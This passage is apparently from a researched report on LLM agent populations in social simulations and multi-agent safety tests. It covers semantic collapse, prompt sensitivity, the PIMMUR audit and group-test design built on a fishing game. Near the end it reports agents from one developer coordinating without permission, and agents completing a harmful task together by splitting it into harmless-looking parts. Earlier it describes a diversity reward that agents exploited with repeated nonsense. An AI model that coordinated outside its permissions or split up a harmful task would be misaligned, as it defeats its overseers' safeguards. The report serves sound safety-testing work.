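The benefit of private anchor faded over time. In the second round, the variance of its public answers was 0.148 higher than in ordinary discussions, but by the tenth round it was 0.066 higher. The advantage of order-balanced debate stayed at about 0.11. Fadel and colleagues recommend pairing any such rule with a limit on the number of rounds, because delaying agreement helps only if the discussion ends before the disagreement is gone.

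### Thirteen interventions in open conversation

The agents in these discussions were given a fixed question, whereas Kong and colleagues placed three copies of a model in a conversation without a topic, goal or reward. They ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds with each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

Let eₜ be the embedding of the t-th block of ten rounds. The distance that a conversation has moved from its starting point is

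D(t) = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁),

where the cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction. Kong and colleagues also measured the same kind of distance between separate conversations at the same stage. They use the term *semantic collapse* for a conversation that explores a narrowing range of meaning while separate conversations stay close to each other.

The agents introduced new words throughout the 1,000 rounds, but the text from the last 500 rounds was at an average distance of only 0.192 from that of the first ten. In a separate analysis based on which words occur together, the estimated effective number of topics per block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. In a comparison on six topics, people's discussions on Reddit ranged more widely than the agents' conversations.

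Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention, testing most of them in three 200-round conversations per model. They changed, among other things, the temperature, the permitted answer length, the memory, the personas, the number of agents and the software that ran the conversation. None reliably restored a broad and coherent range of meaning.

Mixing models was one of the changes that did not restore diversity. Groups of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 did not range more widely than single-model groups. Separate conversations among mixed groups were more alike, by 0.086 on the distance scale, perhaps because every mixed group had the same three models. Kong and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because the baseline pools several models.

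Making agents less agreeable did not help either. Altering the internal activity of Llama 3 8B cut its tendency to side with the user by 58%, but its conversations narrowed as before. A single agent that kept reading and extending its own text also settled into a limited range, which agrees with Fadel and colleagues' finding that isolated agents lose variety too.

Kong and colleagues suggest that the conversation text contributes to the loss of diversity. A model predicts its next words from the conversation so far, so a phrase that has already appeared becomes more likely to appear again. In Llama 3 8B, they examined internal components that match the current text to earlier text and promote whatever followed it. In 61% of 759 such cases, the promoted continuation was the model's top prediction. They present this as a possible explanation that has not been established.

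If this explanation is correct, new material from outside should help restore diversity. The researchers tested this with GPT-4-mini by adding unrelated passages to the agents' prompts every 30 rounds. Each passage shifted the conversation for a while, but none had a lasting effect. The program did not store the passages in the agents' memory, so the test is weak evidence about simulations where outside events have permanent consequences.

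The experiment found no reliable remedy, but with only three conversations per model and condition, it could easily have missed a modest improvement. One prompt told agents to avoid the topics and style of earlier rounds. With this prompt, conversations moved 0.02 to 0.09 further from their starting points in all four models tested, although none of the increases was statistically significant. The prompt did not make separate conversations more different from each other, and with GPT-5.6 Luna it made them more alike.

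Kong and colleagues' measures capture the range of topics rather than the range of opinions or strategies, so agents who talked about a water shortage for 200 rounds would score low even if they disagreed throughout. The findings matter most for long simulations that rely on agents to come up with new plans or problems.

### Training for diversity

Reinforcement learning was the only intervention that significantly increased the distance between Kong and colleagues' conversations. They trained Qwen-7B with a reward for moving away from earlier text:

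r = 0.7 log(1 − s₁) + 0.3 log(1 − s₂),

where s₁ is the similarity of an answer to recent text, including other agents' answers, and s₂ is its similarity to the opening rounds. (The full formula adds a small constant to keep the logarithms finite.)

The agents soon began to repeat nonsense. Each conversation settled on different nonsense, so the distance between conversations rose by 0.26. The distance from the first block also increased, but mostly early on, and the researchers found no significant increase when they measured from the second block instead. The reward had no term for whether the text made sense, apart from a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

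Other training methods preserve variety among good answers. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model so that users can draw on several correct ways to solve a problem, and reports that this keeps solutions varied during later reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming. *Forty Shades of Blue* links different kinds of answers to markers that users can select, and evaluates capability and diversity together.

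Neither method addresses the needs of a simulated society. A public goods game has no correct contribution, so developers can't check quality against a right answer as they can with a mathematics problem. They would need records of human play instead.

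## What should a safety test with simulated agents report?

A safety test with simulated agents should report which models it used, how widely the agents' behavior varied, and how much the result changed when the tester altered the prompts or the mix of models. Its conclusion should claim no more than this evidence supports. No remedy fully restores human variety, so testers have to work with populations that they know lack some of the behavior found among people.

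### Matching the claim to the variety

Wu and colleagues argue that the strength of a claim should depend on how closely the agents match people in both the average and the spread of their behavior. If the average is right but the spread is too small, a researcher can still describe broad patterns in the group's behavior, but exact percentages are doubtful and any single agent's story deserves little trust. If the average is wrong as well, the simulation may be no guide to people at all.

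Of the 21 papers in the review, nine were about questions whose answers depend heavily on variety, such as how opinions or markets develop. Only four of those nine checked both the average and the spread. Most of the 21 papers made cautious claims, and 18 kept to broad patterns.

Even a broad pattern can be wrong near a tipping point, as in Granovetter's crowd, where a slightly larger spread changes the outcome. Wu and colleagues want researchers to check the spread in such cases, but they don't say how large a shortfall is acceptable. A tester can look for the acceptable limit by adding a few scripted agents with extreme behavior and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

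### Six requirements that few simulations meet

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulations from 350 papers that appeared between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR stands for six requirements for simulations of human society. The table shows the share of simulations that met each requirement, excluding those with too little published detail to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | All simulations | Public goods and shared-resource games |
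|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | agents have different backgrounds | 85.4% | 80.0% |
| Interaction | agents respond to each other | 92.6% | 96.4% |
| Memory | agents carry past events forward | 83.5% | 95.5% |
| Minimal control | prompts do not dictate the result | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| Unawareness | agents cannot tell which experiment they are in | 37.7% | 10.5% |
| Realism | researchers compare the results with human data | 36.1% | 29.6% |

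Only 14 of the 576 met all six. The high score for profiles doesn't show that agents behaved differently from one another, because a simulation passed if its agents had any one of six kinds of description, such as an occupation or a personality.

To test whether agents would be unaware of an experiment's purpose, the auditors showed each simulation's prompts to six frontier models and asked what the experiment was about. The models were right 65.2% of the time, and they recognized nearly all the public goods and shared-resource games. An agent that recognizes a famous experiment may act out the textbook result. The problem may grow with capability, since older models scored 50.8% in a pilot, but the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of papers.

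The audit's judgments about minimal control are less reliable, since they also came from models, which agreed only moderately with human reviewers. A rerun of a fake news simulation gives firmer evidence that prompts can determine results. The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that line, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%.

These principles do not apply when the agents themselves are the subject. But someone testing a fleet of software agents still has a reason to disguise a well-known game, because deployed agents will encounter the same conflict of interest in the form of an ordinary work task.

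### Choices that look like details

Changing a prompt without changing its meaning can greatly alter a result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play a Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds, with 30 runs per condition. Every persona described a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff. When the persona was written as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often. Format changed cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a tester who checked only DeepSeek would have thought the choice of format was harmless.

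Describing the game in moral language raised cooperation even though the payoffs stayed the same. Changing how agents saw the record of earlier rounds had little effect.

In a second experiment, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied on a simulated social network. The assortativity of these interactions (how much agents tended to interact with like-minded agents) rose from 0.142 to 0.287 when the starting network linked like-minded agents slightly more often. It rose from 0.247 to 0.277 when each agent's feed held ten posts instead of five. Because the agents' opinions were fixed, these figures measure who interacted with whom, not whether views moved apart.

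Ye and colleagues interpret sensitivity to the network differently from sensitivity to the persona format. Real communities differ in who knows whom, so a result that changes with the network may be true of some communities and not others. Nothing in a real community corresponds to a bulleted persona, so a result that changes with the format depends on the implementation. They recommend that researchers write down the claim and the planned changes before testing, and test more thoroughly for a claim about policy than for an exploratory idea.

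Li and Tao (2026, *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*) argue that convincing role-play does not make a simulated society valid, because much of what happens in a society depends on its institutions and on who learns what. They break a simulation into repeated steps, with rules for what each agent sees, which agents act, and how their actions change the environment. Researchers often leave these rules implicit in prompts or code, and Li and Tao want them written out and logged.

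The order in which agents act would affect the outcome of Shi and colleagues' fishing game, where five agents can each take up to 5 fish and all get nothing if the total exceeds 15. If five greedy agents choose at the same time, their choices total 25 and they all get nothing. If they choose in turn and can see the running total, the first three can take all 15 fish and leave none for the other two, which produces inequality instead of a collapse.

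Li and Tao also want results reported as distributions over many runs instead of a few selected stories. They argue that leaving a rule out of the design only hides the assumption somewhere else, where nobody can test it. This is their answer to the possible objection that explicit rules bring back the rigidity of older simulations without language models.

### Five seats and three models

The fishing game can serve as a worked example. Suppose a tester wants to know how three models, A, B and C, behave in groups of five that choose simultaneously for ten rounds. If only the number of agents on each model matters, there are

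C(5 + 3 − 1, 5) = C(7, 5) = 21

possible groups. They fall into four kinds, and the tester can run them in the order shown below. The last two columns give the share of random groups of each kind under two assumptions about how widely each model is in use.

| Order | Kind of group | Compositions | Each model has a third of the agents | Model A has 80%, B and C 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five copies of one model | 3 | 1% | 33% |
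| 2 | One agent among four on another model | 6 | 12% | 41% |
| 3 | Two agents and three on another model | 6 | 25% | 12% |
| 4 | All three models | 6 | 62% | 15% |

The single-model groups come first because they provide the baseline for each model's earnings. The groups with a lone agent come next because they show how each model fares when outnumbered.

Stopping there would be risky because results can depend on how many agents use each model. In the restaurant game, two Llama agents outearned three GPT agents, but four GPT agents outearned a lone Llama agent. Some failures may also occur only when all three models are present. Grok, for example, stopped contributing only in groups that included a persistent free rider.

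This order is suited to finding causes. Estimating how often a failure would occur requires weighting each composition by how common it is. If the three models have shares a, b and c, and agents meet at random, a group with i, j and k agents on them has probability

5! / (i! j! k!) × aⁱ bʲ cᵏ.

With equal shares, single-model tests cover about 1% of groups. Even when model A has 80% of the agents, two-thirds of groups are mixed.

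### Seats, runs and measures

Agents may react to a seat number or to the order of names in the prompt, so each group should rotate through the seats. Moving every agent one seat along after each game puts each agent in every seat once in five games. This covers every arrangement of one agent with four copies of another. Two copies of one agent and three of another need ten games, because the two can sit side by side or apart, which matters if agents speak in turn.

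Existing tests only partly control for seat position. Guo and colleagues rotated the seats of their five-model team but ran three episodes, so no model can have occupied all five seats. Huynh and colleagues balanced the seats across their whole experiment but kept each model's agents in one fixed block within each condition. They acknowledge that position could therefore affect a comparison between groups.

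Thirty games per composition allow six full rotations, and testing all 21 compositions takes 630 games. The agents in a game react to a shared history, so the sample size for each composition is its 30 games, not the 1,500 individual choices made in them. The tester should also repeat the single-model games with differently formatted prompts, since some models may be far more sensitive to format than others.

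A safety test that uses the fishing game should report more than the average catch. For a public goods game with five players, *M3-BENCH* (2026) also records free riding, inequality and how strongly players match each other's contributions. The fishing test should report the same measures, along with the number of collapses and each model's earnings.

Readers also need to know what a good result would be. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) gives three reference points for a shared-resource game with four players. The group does best if each takes about 11.5 tokens, selfish players would settle at about 18.4, and the resource collapses when the average exceeds 23. With these figures, readers can see that an average of 15 is more restrained than selfish play but still more than is best for the group.

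Reporting only whether a group succeeded can hide large losses. In the shared-disaster game, single-model groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target every time. According to Huynh and colleagues, the Gemini agents kept an average of 20 units each and the Grok agents only 5, because the Grok agents went on paying after the group was safe.

### The scripted free rider

Testers should first add a scripted free rider to the single-model groups, replacing one of the five copies with an agent that takes 5 fish every round. If the other four take 3 each, the total is 17 and everyone gets nothing, but if they take 2 each, the total is 13 and the lake survives. The test shows whether the four reduce their catch to save the lake, and how many fish they give up to do so.

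The script does not violate minimal control as long as the report treats the free riding as an assumption and only the other agents' response as a finding. A second script could take 3 fish until the last round and then 5, which would expose a group that has no margin.

Scripts also make it possible to calculate the best reply. If the other four take t fish in total, and t is below 15, an agent earns most in that round by taking

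the smaller of 5 and 15 − t.

The best reply is 3 when four scripted agents take 3 each, and 5 when they take 2 each. An agent that takes 3 in both cases is probably following a habit, so its good result in the first case is little evidence of how it would adapt. Huynh and colleagues found this pattern in their own game. The models played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best reply was the fair share they usually paid anyway.

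### What solo runs and people add

For the solo reference, each agent could fish alone for ten rounds in a private lake that allows 3 fish per round. If an agent's catch rises from 2 to 3 there, a similar rise in a group is not evidence that the others influenced it. An agent that keeps trying to take 5 and gets nothing has probably misunderstood the rules, so its behavior in a group should not count as greed.

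The human baseline shows whether the agents' range of behavior resembles that of people. It requires people to play the same game in groups of the same size. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) matched its mixed-model groups to human data, with the same number of sessions at each group size from 2 to 17. Thirty human groups for the fishing game would take 150 participants. The expense makes sense if the agents represent a town's residents, but a company testing its own software agents doesn't need a human baseline.

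The fishing game resets after every round, so it cannot show permanent damage. To include it, a tester could use the rule in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), where one round of greed by every agent permanently empties a full stock. The tester could then also report the time until collapse.

### When copies are the right population

Testing with copies of one model is right when an organization runs many of them together. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, includes cases in which agents from a single developer coordinated without permission.

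Anderson argues that a group may lack the safety properties of its members. For example, agents that would each refuse a harmful task might complete it together if each sees only a harmless-looking part. Anderson also expects failures to be correlated, so that when one copy of a model misbehaves in a particular situation, other copies are likely to do the same. Public details of the incidents are incomplete and these lessons are partly speculative, but they still give a reason to test groups as well as individuals. Anderson found group tests in very few of the safety reports that developers publish with their models.

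Copies can fail together because they influence each other or because they all read the same misleading file. A tester can separate these causes by planting the file and running the copies once with messages between them and once without. If they all fail without messages, the shared file is enough to explain the failure. A thousand copies that read one file count as one trial of that file, so the tester needs many different files more than many copies.

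A fleet of agents is often less uniform than it seems, because developers usually have a different model monitor the agents. Anderson recommends choosing a monitor from another model family. A test that omits the monitor, or replaces it with another copy of the agents' model, does not represent the deployment.

### What a clean result rules out

A simple test that finds a failure is useful even if it can't estimate how often the failure would occur. If five agents on deployed models empty the lake even once, the failure is possible, however unusual the group was. When the agents stand for people, a collapse only suggests a hypothesis about people. Ye and colleagues note that some critics would limit all such simulations to suggesting hypotheses.

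The reply is no help when the test finds nothing, because the absence of a failure is informative only if the test would probably have produced one. If a group completes n independent games without a collapse, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its collapse rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The limit is 9.5% for 30 games and 1% for 300. It applies only to that composition, with the same rules and prompts.

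A low failure rate in one group may mean little for other groups, as the results of Huynh and colleagues show. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in all 60 games at three levels of risk, which puts their failure rate below 5%. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, the group failed in 19 of 30 games. Each Gemini agent paid exactly its fair share, so the group had no surplus to make up the difference when the Qwen agent stopped paying in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 paid more than they had to, so they could still reach the target with a Qwen agent in the group.

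That failure may depend on the prompt. After Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen agents in single-model groups paid almost twice as much and began to reach the target. They did not repeat the mixed groups with the new prompt, which might have let the Gemini group with one Qwen agent succeed too.

If all 21 fishing groups gave clean results, a tester could therefore conclude that collapse is uncommon among these three models under the conditions tested. The result would not cover a fourth model, or behavior that none of the three shows. For example, if none of them free-rides, the only evidence about a free rider will come from the games with the script.
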